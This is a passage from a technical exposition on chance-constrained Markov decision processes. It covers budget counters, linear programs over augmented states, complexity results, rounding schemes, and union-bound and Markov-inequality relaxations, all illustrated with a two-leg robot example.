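Lu and Yi write that a budget chance constraint is generally nonconvex and breaks the occupancy-measure structure of constrained MDPs. This is correct for the original states, as the three robots and the pair $(0.7, 0.7)$ show. It is also correct for deterministic policies, which they use in their model-based method, since the average of two deterministic policies is usually not deterministic. It would be wrong for the set of all history-dependent randomised policies, whose trajectory distributions form a convex set with or without the budget limit. Their method tracks the remaining budget, so the violation probability can be computed step by step.

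Papers on reach constraints also describe the feasible region as nonconvex. Schmid and colleagues (2023) list this among the difficulties of limiting the risk over a whole trajectory, and say that per-step limits have the same problem. Per-step limits are linear in the occupancy measure, so the claim about them makes sense only if the unknowns are something else, such as the control inputs. Schmid and colleagues discuss a controller that fixes all its inputs in advance, and suggest that choosing at random among such input sequences could close the duality gap.

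Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, describe the problem of staying in a safe set as nonconvex when the unknowns are the parameters of a policy, such as the weights of a neural network, and the policy sees only the current state. They do not claim strong duality for this problem. Instead they bound the gap by

$$\hat\lambda\,\delta\,\frac{T}{T+1},$$

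where $T$ is the last time step and $\hat\lambda$ is the best penalty in a stricter problem that limits the expected fraction of time spent in unsafe states. For requirement A, counting the Hit and Clear states as steps, $T = 3$ and $\hat\lambda = 8$. The bound is then 3.3, which is useless because no policy earns more than 2. With a limit of 0.01 in place of 0.55, the bound falls to 0.06 and the actual gap is about 0.007. For strict limits, a designer who trains a memoryless policy with penalties may therefore lose little to the duality gap, though the policy could still earn less than one with a flag.

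## Restoring linearity by tracking the budget, and its price

The linear program over complete histories can express any budget limit, but it is far too large to solve. However, only the current state and the total cost so far matter for the rest of the run, so it is enough to add that total to the state.

### The budget counter

Suppose that every cost is a non-negative integer, and so is the budget $B$. The budget counter $k_t$ starts at 0 and adds up the costs, but never goes above $B+1$:

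$$k_0 = 0, \qquad k_{t+1} = \min\big(k_t + c(s_t,a_t),\ B+1\big).$$

A value of $B+1$ means that the run is over budget. Haase and Kiefer (2014), in *The Odds of Staying on Budget*, note that the exact total does not need to be tracked beyond the budget. Once a run exceeds the budget, whether by one unit or fifty, it has broken the limit and cannot undo it. If the run goes on earning reward afterwards, the over-budget states must stay in the model, since the controller still has to act in them.

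The state of the augmented MDP is the pair $(s,k)$. Overspending means entering the set of states with $k = B+1$, which the run can never leave, so the budget chance constraint becomes a reach constraint. The flag is the special case $B = 0$, where the counter takes only the values 0 and 1.

Write $d_t(s,k,a)$ for the probability that, at step $t$, the system is in state $s$ with counter $k$ and the controller takes action $a$. The program is to

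$$\text{maximise } \sum_{t=0}^{T} \sum_{s,k,a} d_t(s,k,a)\, r(s,a)$$

subject to

$$\sum_a d_0(s,k,a) = \begin{cases}\mu(s) & \text{if } k = 0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

$$\sum_a d_{t+1}(s',k',a) = \sum_{\substack{(s,k,a):\\ \min(k+c(s,a),\,B+1)\,=\,k'}} p(s' \mid s,a)\, d_t(s,k,a),$$

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\ \sum_{\substack{(s,k,a):\\ k \,\le\, B \,<\, k+c(s,a)}} d_t(s,k,a) \le \delta, \qquad d_t(s,k,a) \ge 0.$$

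The budget constraint limits the total flow through actions that take a run from within the budget to over it. A run can go over budget only once, so this total is $P(\text{cost} > B)$. As before, dividing flows gives the policy, but the action probabilities now depend on the counter.

*Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (Chávez and Li, 2026) describes a more general form of this trick. To handle any function $f$ of the total cost, it charges $f(x+c) - f(x)$ for a step that costs $c$ when the total so far is $x$. These charges add up to $f(\text{total}) - f(0)$ because the intermediate terms cancel. For a budget limit, $f$ is 0 up to $B$ and 1 above it, so the charge is 1 on the step that crosses the budget and 0 on all others. With a different $f$ and a counter that continues past $B$, the same construction gives the expected amount of overspending.

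The counter also makes it possible to check a given policy. Let $q_t(s,k)$ be the probability that the run ends over budget, starting from state $s$ with counter $k$ at step $t$. After the last step it is 1 if $k = B+1$ and 0 otherwise, and before that

$$q_t(s,k) = \sum_a \pi_t(a \mid s,k) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\ q_{t+1}\big(s',\ \min(k+c(s,a),\,B+1)\big).$$

Lu and Yi use the same recursion with a counter that counts down instead of up. It starts at the full budget, subtracts each cost, and drops to $-1$ when the budget runs out.

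### Requirement B worked through

Requirement B limits the probability of more than one unit of damage to 0.10. The budget is one unit, so the counter has three values: 0, 1 and over. When the robot reaches leg two, its counter is at 0 or 1, which separates undamaged from damaged just as the flag did for requirement A.

The unknowns are also the same: $x$ is the probability of going fast on leg one, and $u$ and $v$ are the probabilities of finishing it undamaged or damaged and then going fast on leg two. Only a damaged robot can go over budget, and it does so half the time when it goes fast. The program is to

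$$\text{maximise } x + u + v$$

subject to

$$\frac{v}{2} \le 0.10, \qquad u \le 1 - \frac{x}{2}, \qquad v \le \frac{x}{2}, \qquad x \le 1, \qquad x,u,v \ge 0.$$

The budget limit gives $v \le 0.2$, and the constraints on $u$ and $x$ give $x + u \le 1 + x/2 \le 1.5$. The reward is therefore at most 1.7, and $x = 1$, $u = 0.5$, $v = 0.2$ attains it. Dividing flows gives a policy under which the robot always goes fast on leg one. On leg two, it always goes fast if it is undamaged and goes fast with probability $0.2/0.5 = 0.4$ if it is damaged. Two units of damage occur with probability $0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.10$.

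The best memoryless policy earns 1.4, so the counter adds 0.3 to the reward. It adds more when the limit is stricter. If the owner tolerates no chance of two units, a robot with a counter can still go fast on leg one, and again on leg two if it is undamaged, for a reward of 1.5. A memoryless robot has to go slow on one leg and earns 1.

One counter is enough for several limits on the same cost, because a run that exceeds a larger budget also exceeds every smaller one. An owner who wants A and B can put both limits into one program, with the constraints $(x+u)/2 \le 0.55$ and $v/2 \le 0.10$.

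| Requirement | Fast on leg one | Fast on leg two if undamaged | Fast on leg two if damaged | Expected reward | P(any damage) | P(damage > 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| A and B | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

Under A the undamaged robot is the cautious one, and under B it is the damaged one.

The penalty method also works here. It subtracts $\lambda$ from the reward once, when the run goes over budget. If $\lambda$ is below 2, the robot always goes fast, with a reward of 2 and a risk of 0.25. If $\lambda$ is above 2, the robot goes slow when damaged, with a reward of 1.5 and no risk. Choosing randomly between these two policies, with probability $(0.25 - 0.10)/0.25 = 0.6$ for the cautious one, gives a reward of 1.7, the same as the linear program's.

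### How large the model becomes

An integer budget $B$ needs $B+2$ counter values. With a budget of 1,000, a model of 10,000 states grows to about 10 million. A second budget of 1,000 for a different cost, such as time in addition to fuel, needs its own counter, which brings the model to about 10 billion states. Adding a flag for each of many unsafe sets also multiplies the number of states, but by 2 per flag rather than 1,002 per counter.

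For a run of 100 steps with 10 actions, the linear program for a single budget of 1,000 would have about 10 billion unknowns. Bisection on the penalty is more practical at this size. Each pass works backwards through the 100 steps and updates 10 million values at each step. Apart from the policy, the computer needs to hold the values for only two steps at a time.

The augmented model does not need every combination of state and counter. McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study budgets that the run must never exceed. They build the model forwards from the start so that it contains only totals the run can reach. They also point out that totals too low for the remaining steps to exceed the budget can all share one value. Suppose that no action costs more than 20 and that the budget is 1,000 for 100 steps. After 10 steps the total is at most 200. With 10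 steps left, a run that has spent 800 or less cannot exceed the budget. Leaving out the unreachable totals and merging the safe ones roughly halves the model, but it is still much larger than the model without the counter.

### Why the growth is hard to avoid

Adding a zero to the budget $B$ makes the input one character longer but the counter ten times as large. An algorithm like this is called pseudo-polynomial, because its running time is polynomial in $B$ but exponential in the number of digits of $B$. One might hope for a method that works with the digits directly, as ordinary addition does.

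A run with no decisions shows what such a method would have to do. Suppose each of four charges, 3, 5, 6 and 7, applies independently with probability 1/2, and the budget is 10. All 16 subsets of charges are equally likely, so the probability of staying within budget is the number of subsets that add up to at most 10, divided by 16. Eight subsets fit: the empty set, each charge alone, and 3 together with 5, 6 or 7. The probability is therefore exactly 0.5.

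With $n$ charges, the probability of staying within budget is the number of subsets that fit the budget, divided by $2^n$. Any method that computes budget probabilities exactly can therefore count these subsets. When the charges are small numbers, the counter does this quickly by recording the probability of each running total. But a list of 60 charges with 16 digits each, short enough for a single page, has more than $10^{18}$ subsets, and the counter could need more than $10^{17}$ values.

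Haase and Kiefer (2015) prove in *The Complexity of the Kth Largest Subset Problem and Related Problems* that deciding whether at least $K$ subsets fit within a bound is PP-complete, meaning that it is in the class PP and at least as hard as every other problem in PP. A yes-or-no problem is in PP if some randomised polynomial-time algorithm answers yes with probability at least 1/2 exactly when yes is correct. With 60 charges, a single subset changes this probability by less than $10^{-18}$, so repeating the algorithm does not settle a close case in any reasonable time.

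PP contains NP, the class of problems whose yes answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. PP is probably much larger than NP. Toda proved that polynomial-time algorithms could solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of classes that extends NP, if they could get the answer to any PP problem in a single step.

This means that even checking one fixed policy exactly is hard. Once the policy is fixed, no decisions remain and the MDP becomes a Markov chain, a process that moves at random from state to state. The coin-toss run above is a Markov chain without loops. The difficulty comes from requiring an exact answer, since simulation can estimate the same probability to within a percentage point with little computation.

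### What decisions and loops add

Choosing a policy is harder still. Even a controller whose only aim is to stay within budget may have to consider how much it has already spent, and the action with the lower expected cost is not always the better choice. Haase and Kiefer (2014) give a small example with a budget of 5. The first step costs 1 or 3 with equal probability. The controller then chooses between an action that costs 3 for certain and one that costs 1 or 6 with equal probability.

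After a first cost of 1, the certain action is best, because it brings the total to 4, which is within budget. After a first cost of 3, the certain action would bring the total to 6, which is over budget, so the controller should gamble, which keeps it within budget half the time. Overall, it succeeds with probability 3/4. A controller that does not know the first cost succeeds with probability 1/2 whichever action it takes, and randomising does not help.

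The hardness proof makes the controller depend on the total as strongly as possible. It starts from a game in which two players take turns deciding whether to add numbers from a list to a running sum. The first player wins if the sum ends exactly at a target. Deciding whether that player can always win is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with polynomial memory.

Haase and Kiefer replace the game's opponent with coin tosses and its numbers with costs. A budget only penalises a total that is too high, whereas in the game a low total also loses, so they give the controller a reason to spend. Each time the run incurs a cost, it has a small chance, proportional to that cost, of ending at once. A run that never ends this way incurs a final cost that takes it over the budget. The best plan is then to spend as much as possible without going over, which means aiming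 for the budget exactly.

The table lists known results on whether the total cost can stay within budget with at least a required probability. For an MDP, the question is whether some policy achieves this. Maximising reward under this constraint is at least as hard, because it also requires determining whether any policy meets the constraint.

| Model and limit | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Markov chain without loops, one budget | PP-complete |
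| Markov chain with loops, one budget | PP-hard, in the counting hierarchy |
| MDP without loops, one budget | PSPACE-complete |
| MDP with loops, one budget | PSPACE-hard, in EXP |
| MDP with loops, combined limits on one total | EXP-complete |

A run with a moderate fixed number of steps belongs in the rows without loops, because keeping a separate copy of each state for each step removes every loop.

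The counting hierarchy consists of problems solvable by nesting PP computations to a fixed depth. Haase, Kiefer and Lohrey (2016) showed in *Efficient Quantile Computation in Markov Chains via Counting Problems for Parikh Images* that the cost-budget problem for Markov chains with loops is in this hierarchy. The 2014 paper had shown only that polynomial memory is enough, so the 2016 result is evidence that the problem is easier for these chains than for MDPs.

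EXP is the class of problems solvable in time exponential in the length of the input. The counter puts all these problems in EXP, because $B$ is exponential in its number of digits. The last row concerns limits such as "the total is exactly 500" or "between 80 and 100". EXP-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so the conclusion in that row does not depend on any unproved conjecture.

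Haase and Kiefer left open whether the problem is also EXP-hard for a single budget. Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues later proved in *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (2018) that computing an optimal policy for a run of $n$ steps is EXP-complete when $n$ is written in binary. A limit of $n$ steps is a budget of $n$ in which every action costs one unit, so their theorem suggests that a single budget can be just as hard.

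Conversely, a designer may want to know the smallest budget that suffices with a given probability. Haase and Kiefer show that finding it is about as hard as the original question, because it can be found by binary search over budgets. For a fixed policy, one pass with a large enough counter is enough, because it gives the probability of every total. In the example with charges of 3, 5, 6 and 7, the smallest budget that suffices with probability 0.75 is 14.

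### Discounted costs and costs of both signs

Tracking the budget works well when costs are non-negative integers and are not discounted. For costs summed until a target is reached, Randour and colleagues solve the problem in time polynomial in the size of the model and pseudo-polynomial in the budget. With budgets for several different costs, the time is exponential in the size of the requirement but still polynomial in the size of the model.

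With discounting, a finite counter may no longer be enough to track the budget. If the controller has $b$ left and spends $c$, it has $(b-c)/\gamma$ left in the next step's units, and this can take infinitely many values on an endless run. Randour and colleagues link the exact problem to a long-standing problem that is not known to be decidable. Their algorithm therefore allows a small zone of uncertainty around the threshold and is correct outside it. Even this version of the problem is NP-hard for a single constraint, and combining their reduction with the result on counting subsets shows that it is PP-hard.

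In practice, the designer can cut the run off once the remaining discounted cost is negligible. If each step costs at most 1, Lu and Yi stop after

$$H = \left\lceil \frac{\log\big(1/((1-\gamma)\,\alpha)\big)}{1-\gamma} \right\rceil$$

steps, after which the rest of the run can add at most $\alpha$ to the total. For $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, this is 106 steps. Subtracting $\alpha$ from the budget in advance keeps the limit valid for the endless run.

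Costs can be both positive and negative when, for example, a robot can recharge or a trader can make gains. For runs of unlimited length with several such costs, Randour and colleagues prove that the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case. With only one cost, it is unknown whether an algorithm exists, but *Positivity-hardness results on Markov decision processes* (2023) proves that the problem is at least as hard as the Positivity problem. The Positivity problem is to decide whether a sequence ever becomes negative when each term is a fixed combination of earlier ones, as in the Fibonacci sequence.

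*On Skolem-hardness and saturation points in Markov decision processes* (2020) notes that the probabilities can be irrational even without decisions. Suppose an account starts at zero and, at each step, gains 2 or loses 1 with equal probability. Let $x$ be the probability that it ever falls one unit below its current level. With probability 1/2, it does so on the first step. Otherwise it rises two units and then has to fall three, one at a time, which happens with probability $x^3$. Hence $x = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 x^3$, and the relevant solution is $x = (\sqrt5 - 1)/2 \approx 0.618$. A finite linear program with rational coefficients always has a rational optimum, so no such program can give this probability exactly.

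These difficulties disappear if the run has a fixed length, because the total then has only finitely many possible values. They also disappear if the quantity has a natural ceiling and the limit applies at every step. For example, a fuel tank has a maximum capacity and the run fails once the tank is empty, so a counter from zero to that capacity is enough even on an endless run. If the limit applies only to the final total, however, a run that is over budget may come back under it, so the counter must also track totals above $B$.

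### Choosing a coarser unit

The size of the counter depends on the budget measured in cost units, rather than on the number itself. If every cost is a multiple of 50, the designer can divide all costs and the budget by 50 (and round the budget down) without changing the problem. Very large costs don't make the counter larger either, since any cost above $B$ takes the run over budget.

McMahan and Zhu bound the number of different cost totals for budgets that the run must never exceed. If each cost needs at most $k$ bits, a run of $H$ steps has at most $H \cdot 2^{k+1}$ different totals, or about 51,000 for 100 steps and 8-bit costs. The method therefore runs in polynomial time if $k$ grows only logarithmically with the model's size. They remark that the method is technically polynomial in practice because computers store numbers with a fixed precision, but for 100 steps and 32-bit costs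 the bound is already above 800 billion.

When costs have many digits, the designer can round them. Lu and Yi choose a unit $\eta$, round the budget down to a multiple of it and round every charge up. If the rounded total is within the rounded budget, then

$$\sum_t c_t \ \le\ \eta \sum_t \left\lceil \frac{c_t}{\eta} \right\rceil \ \le\ \eta \left\lfloor \frac{B}{\eta} \right\rfloor \ \le\ B,$$

so the true total is within the true budget. A policy that meets the limit in the rounded model therefore also meets it in the real one.

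Rounding can reduce the achievable reward, because it can make an acceptable run appear to exceed the budget. Over $n$ steps, the rounded charges exceed the true ones by less than $n\eta$, and rounding the budget down removes less than $\eta$. Steps with zero cost add no rounding error. Every run with a true total of at most $B - (n+1)\eta$ still stays within the rounded budget, so the rounded optimum is at least as good as the true optimum for that smaller budget. Suppose a vehicle has 40 litres of fuel, measured in millilitres, for 100 steps. A unit of 10 ml reduces the counter from 40,002 values to 4,002 and makes at most about one litre unusable. A unit of 100 ml reduces it to 402 values but may make about 10 litres unusable.

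Lu and Yi point out that a policy whose total often falls just below the budget can meet the true limit and still fail the rounded test. The two-leg robot is an extreme case. With a rounding unit of 0.3, the budget of one unit of damage rounds down to 3, while the charge for one unit of damage rounds up to 4. A single unit of damage is then over budget, so requirement B becomes a limit of 0.10 on the probability of any damage, and the best reward falls from 1.7 to 0.3. With a rounding unit of 0.25, the budget and the charge are both exactly 4, so rounding has no effect. It is therefore better to choose a rounding unit that divides the common costs evenly.

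### Rounding in the other direction

A designer who can accept slightly exceeding the budget can round costs down instead. McMahan and Zhu do this for budgets that must never be exceeded, rounding each cost down to a multiple of $\varepsilon/H$ for a run of $H$ steps. The resulting policy earns at least the true optimum and exceeds the budget by at most $\varepsilon$.

The same rounding works with the linear program for a budget chance constraint. Every policy that meets the original limit also meets the rounded one, since rounding down only lowers the total. The program's optimum is therefore at least the true optimum. The true total exceeds the rounded one by at most $\varepsilon$, so the policy from the program satisfies

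$$P(\text{cost} > B + \varepsilon) \le \delta.$$

The counter needs about $BH/\varepsilon$ values, which is moderate unless $B$ is enormous compared with $\varepsilon$.

Running the program once with costs rounded up and once with costs rounded down brackets the true answer. In the example with charges of 3, 5, 6 and 7 and a budget of 10, rounding up to multiples of 2 gives 4, 6, 6 and 8, and 7 of the 16 subsets fit the budget. Rounding down gives 2, 4, 6 and 6, and 10 subsets fit. With the exact charges, 8 fit.

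To stay strictly within the budget, McMahan and Zhu run their algorithm with a budget of $B - \varepsilon$, so that any overspend still ends below $B$. The policy is then guaranteed only to earn at least the optimum for the smaller budget. They prove that the optimum can jump when the budget changes slightly, as it did for the two-leg robot, so the guaranteed value can be much less than the optimum for $B$.

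Their experiments suggest that such jumps are not typical. At each step, the controller could take or leave an item with a random value and a random cost between 0 and 1. With budgets of 0.1 and 10 and up to 50 steps, the overspending version and the strict version earned similar amounts even in the trials where they differed most. The exact method needed about a minute for 15 steps, because the number of possible totals can double at each step, while the rounded method handled 100 steps in about 2 seconds. (In these timing tests the budget was at least as large as the number of steps and so could never bind. They measure the work of tracking totals rather than the quality of the policies.)

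### McMahan's approximation and the lower bounds it matches

The linear program may return a randomised policy, which some owners will not accept. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. Finding even one deterministic policy that meets a single chance constraint exactly is NP-hard. So unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe, an efficient method has to relax the constraint.

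McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, gives a method that does so, for deterministic and randomised policies. Let $V^*$ be the best expected reward under the original limit. The algorithm returns a policy with

$$E[\text{reward}] \ge V^*, \qquad P(\text{cost} > B + \varepsilon) \le \delta + \varepsilon,$$

or correctly reports that no policy meets the original limit. It thus relaxes both the budget and the permitted probability, but gives up no reward. It runs in polynomial time if the costs are at most polynomially large and the number of constraints is fixed.

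The method begins with a rounded cost counter, which turns the budget limit into a limit on expected cost. It then gives the controller a risk allowance $b$, the probability of overspending that is still permitted from the current state onwards. With each action, the controller also decides how to divide the allowance among the possible next states. For a step that does not itself go over budget, the shares $b_{s'}$ must satisfy

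$$\sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, b_{s'} \le b.$$

The two-leg robot starts with an allowance of 0.10. If it goes fast on leg one, it is damaged half the time. An undamaged robot can no longer suffer two units of damage and needs no allowance, so a damaged robot can have an allowance of 0.10/0.5 = 0.2. Going fast on leg two would carry a risk of 0.5, which exceeds this allowance, so a damaged deterministic robot must go slow, and the policy earns 1.5 overall. A damaged randomised robot can use the full 0.2 by going fast with probability 0.4.

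When there are many possible next states, finding the best way to divide the allowance among them is as hard as the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit. McMahan goes through the next states one at a time and rounds the allowance used so far. This rounding adds the extra $\varepsilon$ to the permitted probability. The linear program with a rounded counter avoids this extra $\varepsilon$ for randomised policies.

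If the owner will not accept a risk above $\delta$, the designer can run the algorithm with a limit of $\delta - \varepsilon$. For requirement B and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the budget slack makes no difference because damage comes in whole units. With a limit of 0.10, the algorithm may return a policy with a risk of up to 0.15. With a limit of 0.05, it keeps the risk within 0.10, and a randomised policy is guaranteed a reward of at least 1.6, compared with the true optimum of 1.7. For a limit of one in a thousand, $\varepsilon$ would have to be well below 0.001.

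McMahan describes the guarantee as the best possible, because dropping any of its conditions makes the problem NP-hard. Without the relaxation, finding a feasible policy is NP-hard. McMahan and Zhu show that the problem remains NP-hard even with the relaxation if costs can be arbitrarily large. Multiplying all costs and the budget by a million, for example, leaves the original problem unchanged but makes a slack of one unit negligible. If the number of constraints can grow with the size of the model, even as slowly as a fixed root of that size, finding a policy that meets them all to within $\varepsilon$ is also NP-hard.

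A faster algorithm may exist despite these lower bounds. For one constraint, this algorithm's stated running time grows as $H^7 S^6/\varepsilon^3$, where $S$ is the number of states after adding the cost counter. The counter multiplies the number of states by a factor that grows as $H^2/\varepsilon$, so the running time grows as $H^{19}/\varepsilon^9$ in terms of $H$ and $\varepsilon$. This makes the running-time bound useless as a practical estimate, even for short runs. A designer who can accept randomised actions is better off solving the rounded linear program or its penalty version.

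## Replacing the exact constraint with an easier one

A budget counter can make a model too large to solve. Much existing software also accepts only limits on expected costs, so it cannot use even a single flag directly. Designers therefore often replace the exact limit with one that is easier to compute. The replacement is safe to use if every policy that meets it also meets the original limit, but it may reduce the achievable reward.

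### Adding up the risks of all steps

Let $N$ be the number of steps that a run spends in the unsafe set $U$. A run that enters $U$ has $N \ge 1$, so a variable that is 1 if the run enters $U$ and 0 otherwise is never larger than $N$. Taking expected values gives Boole's inequality, also known as the union bound:

$$P(\text{enter } U) \le E[N] = \sum_t P(s_t \in U) = \sum_t \sum_{s \in U} \sum_a d_t(s,a).$$

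The right side is linear in the ordinary occupancy measure. Requiring it to be at most $\delta$ gives a constrained MDP on the original states, with a cost of 1 for every unsafe step. Every policy that meets this limit also meets the reach constraint. *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* (Ono, Pavone and colleagues, 2014) solves this problem with a penalty and dynamic programming. Its Mars simulations use real terrain data and four million states at each time step.

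In requirement A, each fast leg adds 1/2 to $E[N]$, whatever the robot remembers. A limit of 0.55 therefore allows 1.1 fast legs on average, for a reward of 1.1 instead of the 1.6 possible under the exact constraint. Some of the permitted risk goes unused because a run with two units of damage counts twice. For example, a robot that goes fast on each leg with probability 0.55 reaches the limit on $E[N]$, but its probability of any damage is only 0.474. If the run ended at the first damage, $N$ could not exceed 1, and $E[N]$ would equal the probability of any damage.

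Ono and colleagues argue that little is lost when the permitted risk is small. If failures at different steps are independent, with probabilities $p_t$ that add up to at most $\delta$, then

$$E[N] - P(\text{enter } U) \le \sum_{s<t} p_s p_t \le \frac{\delta^2}{2}.$$

They report that operators of the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity required at least a 91 and 96 percent chance of a safe landing, respectively. For these limits, the overcount would be at most 0.4 and 0.08 percentage points.

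Independence is a strong assumption, however, because a controller with a flag can react to a failure. For any limit $\delta$ up to 0.5 on the probability of damage, the best two-leg policy with a flag goes fast on leg one with probability $2\delta$, and goes fast on leg two only if it was damaged on leg one. It earns $3\delta$. A policy that meets the constraint from Boole's inequality earns at most $2\delta$, which is a third less however strict the limit. Failures are also far from independent when a system stays in $U$ after entering. A run that spends ten steps there uses ten times as much of the allowance as a run that leaves after one.

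Control engineers often replace the joint limit with a separate limit on each constraint, set so that the permitted risks add up to no more than the allowance. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) does this and chooses each constraint's share of the allowance while the controller is running. *Event Constrained Programming* (2025) notes that people usually choose equal shares, because optimising the shares tends to make the problem intractable, and that even the best shares are quite conservative in practice. In an MDP, solving the linear program also determines the shares, with no extra computation, because the program limits only their sum. This matters when some steps are worth more risk than others. If a fast first leg earned 3 instead of 1, the linear program would give that leg most of the allowance and the resulting policy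 would earn 3.1, compared with 2.2 under equal shares.

Discounting weakens the guarantee. Mestres and colleagues found that it improved training in practice, and worked out what it costs. Suppose the designer requires

$$E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^T \gamma^t\, 1_U(s_t)\Big] \le \frac{\delta}{T+1}\sum_{t=0}^T \gamma^t.$$

The probability of entering $U$ is then at most $\delta\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the average of $\gamma^{-t}$ over the steps. For $T = 100$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, $\kappa$ is about 1.72, so setting $\delta$ to 5 percent guarantees only that the probability is at most 8.6 percent. Dividing $\delta$ by $\kappa$ restores the 5 percent guarantee but makes the limit more conservative.

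### How much the sum costs in simulation

Schmid and colleagues (2023) compared their exact method with that of Ono and colleagues on a simulated unicycle, a vehicle that moves 3 units per step and whose controller chooses only the heading. Random disturbances with a standard deviation of about 2.2 push it in each direction. The total cost is the squared distance from the origin at each step, summed over about 20 steps. The computation used a grid of 50 by 50 positions and 8 headings.

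In the main test, the unsafe set lies in the middle of the map, where the cost is lowest. With a required safety of 0.6, the exact method found a policy with cost 4122, and the Boole-based method found one with cost 5822, 41 percent higher.

In the paper's comparison at a required safety of 0.1, the exact method costs 1522. Using Boole's sum to choose policies but measuring their safety correctly costs 3330. Using the sum for both, as Ono and colleagues do, costs 4113. About 70 percent of the extra cost therefore comes from choosing worse policies, and about 30 percent comes from overestimating their risk.

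The policies are worse because the method penalizes every unsafe step, not only the first. Schmid and colleagues illustrate this with two policies that have equal cost over three steps. The first becomes unsafe at the first step with probability 0.1 and then stays unsafe. The second becomes unsafe only at the last step, with probability 0.2. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per unsafe step, the expected penalty is $0.3\lambda$ for the first policy and $0.2\lambda$ for the second, so the method ranks the second higher even though it is twice as likely to become unsafe. Raising $\lambda$ widens the difference and cannot correct the ranking. Applying the penalty once per run, at the first violation, ranks the policies correctly, with expected penalties of $0.1\lambda$ and $0.2\lambda$.

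The same effect appears in their fishery, where a stock below 13 units almost never recovers. A collapse incurs a penalty at nearly every remaining step, so an early collapse is penalized many more times than a late one. The policy with repeated penalties therefore fishes cautiously for most of the run and then crashes the stock near the end. Its true probability of staying safe is 75 percent, and it catches 121.69 units, compared with 130.13 for the exact policy. The original Boole-based method finds no solution for this requirement, because no policy brings the summed risk below 0.25.

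These comparisons may overstate what a real owner would lose by using the easier constraint. Once a unicycle with a flag has entered the unsafe set, it faces no further penalty for staying there, so it collects the low costs in the middle of the map. Schmid and colleagues (2026) point out that such savings are meaningless if the violation is a crash. In another layout, with the true safety of both policies set to 0.9, the exact policy's advantage was much smaller, with an average cost of 7260 against 7580 over 150 simulated runs.

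### A bound on the loss

Chen and colleagues prove a theorem that limits how much reward the sum can lose. Let $R^*$ be the best reward under the exact reach constraint, and $R_{\text{sum}}$ the best reward when the expected fraction of unsafe steps is at most $\delta/(T+1)$. Since a run has $T+1$ steps, this is the same limit as $E[N] \le \delta$. Then

$$R_{\text{sum}} \le R^* \le R_{\text{sum}} + \hat\lambda\,\delta\,\frac{T}{T+1},$$

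where $\hat\lambda$ is, as in their bound on the duality gap, the best penalty for the limit on the fraction.

The first inequality follows from Boole's inequality, because every policy that meets the limit on the sum also meets the exact constraint. For the second, Chen and colleagues consider a looser problem that limits the expected fraction of unsafe steps to $\delta$. A run has at most $T+1$ unsafe steps if it enters $U$ and none otherwise, so $E[N] \le (T+1)\,P(\text{enter } U)$, and every policy that meets the exact constraint meets the looser one. Raising the limit on the expected fraction from $\delta/(T+1)$ to $\delta$ relaxes it by $\delta T/(T+1)$. Under strong duality, each unit of relaxation adds at most $\hat\lambda$ to the best reward, which gives the bound.

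The theorem assumes a run of fixed length and a family of policies that can represent every memoryless policy. A family that can only approximate them, such as a neural network of limited size, adds an error to the upper bound. The proof also uses strong duality for the problem with expected costs, which an earlier theorem establishes. The argument does not depend on what the states are, so it also applies to a model with a flag.

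For requirement A, $R_{\text{sum}} = 1.1$ and the added term is again 3.3, so the theorem shows only that $R^*$ is between 1.1 and 4.4. The bound is loose because it covers the case where failing runs are unsafe at every step. If the designer knows that no run can have more than $m$ unsafe steps, the same proof works with $m-1$ in place of $T$ in the numerator. The two-leg robot has $m = 2$, which lowers the upper end to 2.2. With $m = 1$ the added term is zero, because Boole's inequality is then exact.

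How much the term shrinks for strict limits depends on how fast $\hat\lambda$ grows. Chen and colleagues trained policies for a simulated robot among five obstacles, using various fixed penalties. At the same measured safety, penalizing the probability of failure gave higher returns than penalizing the fraction of unsafe steps. The theorem's bound was conservative but tightened as safety increased. In a second task with one obstacle, 100 steps and a less flexible family of policies, the bound did not noticeably tighten.

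They also report a test on a simulated car, in which the method with a probability constraint earned a reward of 14.62 and was safe in 99.1 percent of runs, while a method with an expected-cost constraint earned 7.85 and was safe in 89.4 percent. The two methods also use different learning algorithms, so the constraint may explain only part of the difference.

### Limiting the average cost

For budgets, the simplest replacement limits the expected total cost. Let $C \ge 0$ be the total cost of a run. For any $a > 0$, a run with $C \ge a$ contributes at least $a$ to the average, and every other run contributes at least 0. This gives Markov's inequality:

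$$E[C] \ge a\,P(C \ge a), \qquad \text{so} \qquad P(C \ge a) \le \frac{E[C]}{a}.$$

With $a = B$, the limit $E[C] \le \delta B$ guarantees $P(C > B) \le \delta$. If costs are whole numbers, any total above $B$ is at least $B+1$, so $E[C] \le \delta(B+1)$ is enough. Setting $B = 0$ and $C = N$ gives Boole's inequality.

Requirement B has $\delta = 0.10$ and $B = 1$, so the constraint from Markov's inequality limits expected damage to 0.2. The reward is always twice the expected damage, so the robot earns at most 0.4, compared with 1.7 under the exact constraint. The limit excludes even the policy of going fast on one leg and slow on the other, which can never cause two units of damage.

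Someone who knows the model can do somewhat better. In the two-leg example, among policies with the same expected damage, the one most likely to cause two units of damage goes fast on leg two only if the robot is already damaged. Its risk of two units is a third of its expected damage, so limiting expected damage to 0.3 guarantees requirement B for all policies within the limit. The best of these policies earns 0.6, and no other limit on expected damage with the same guarantee allows a policy to earn more.

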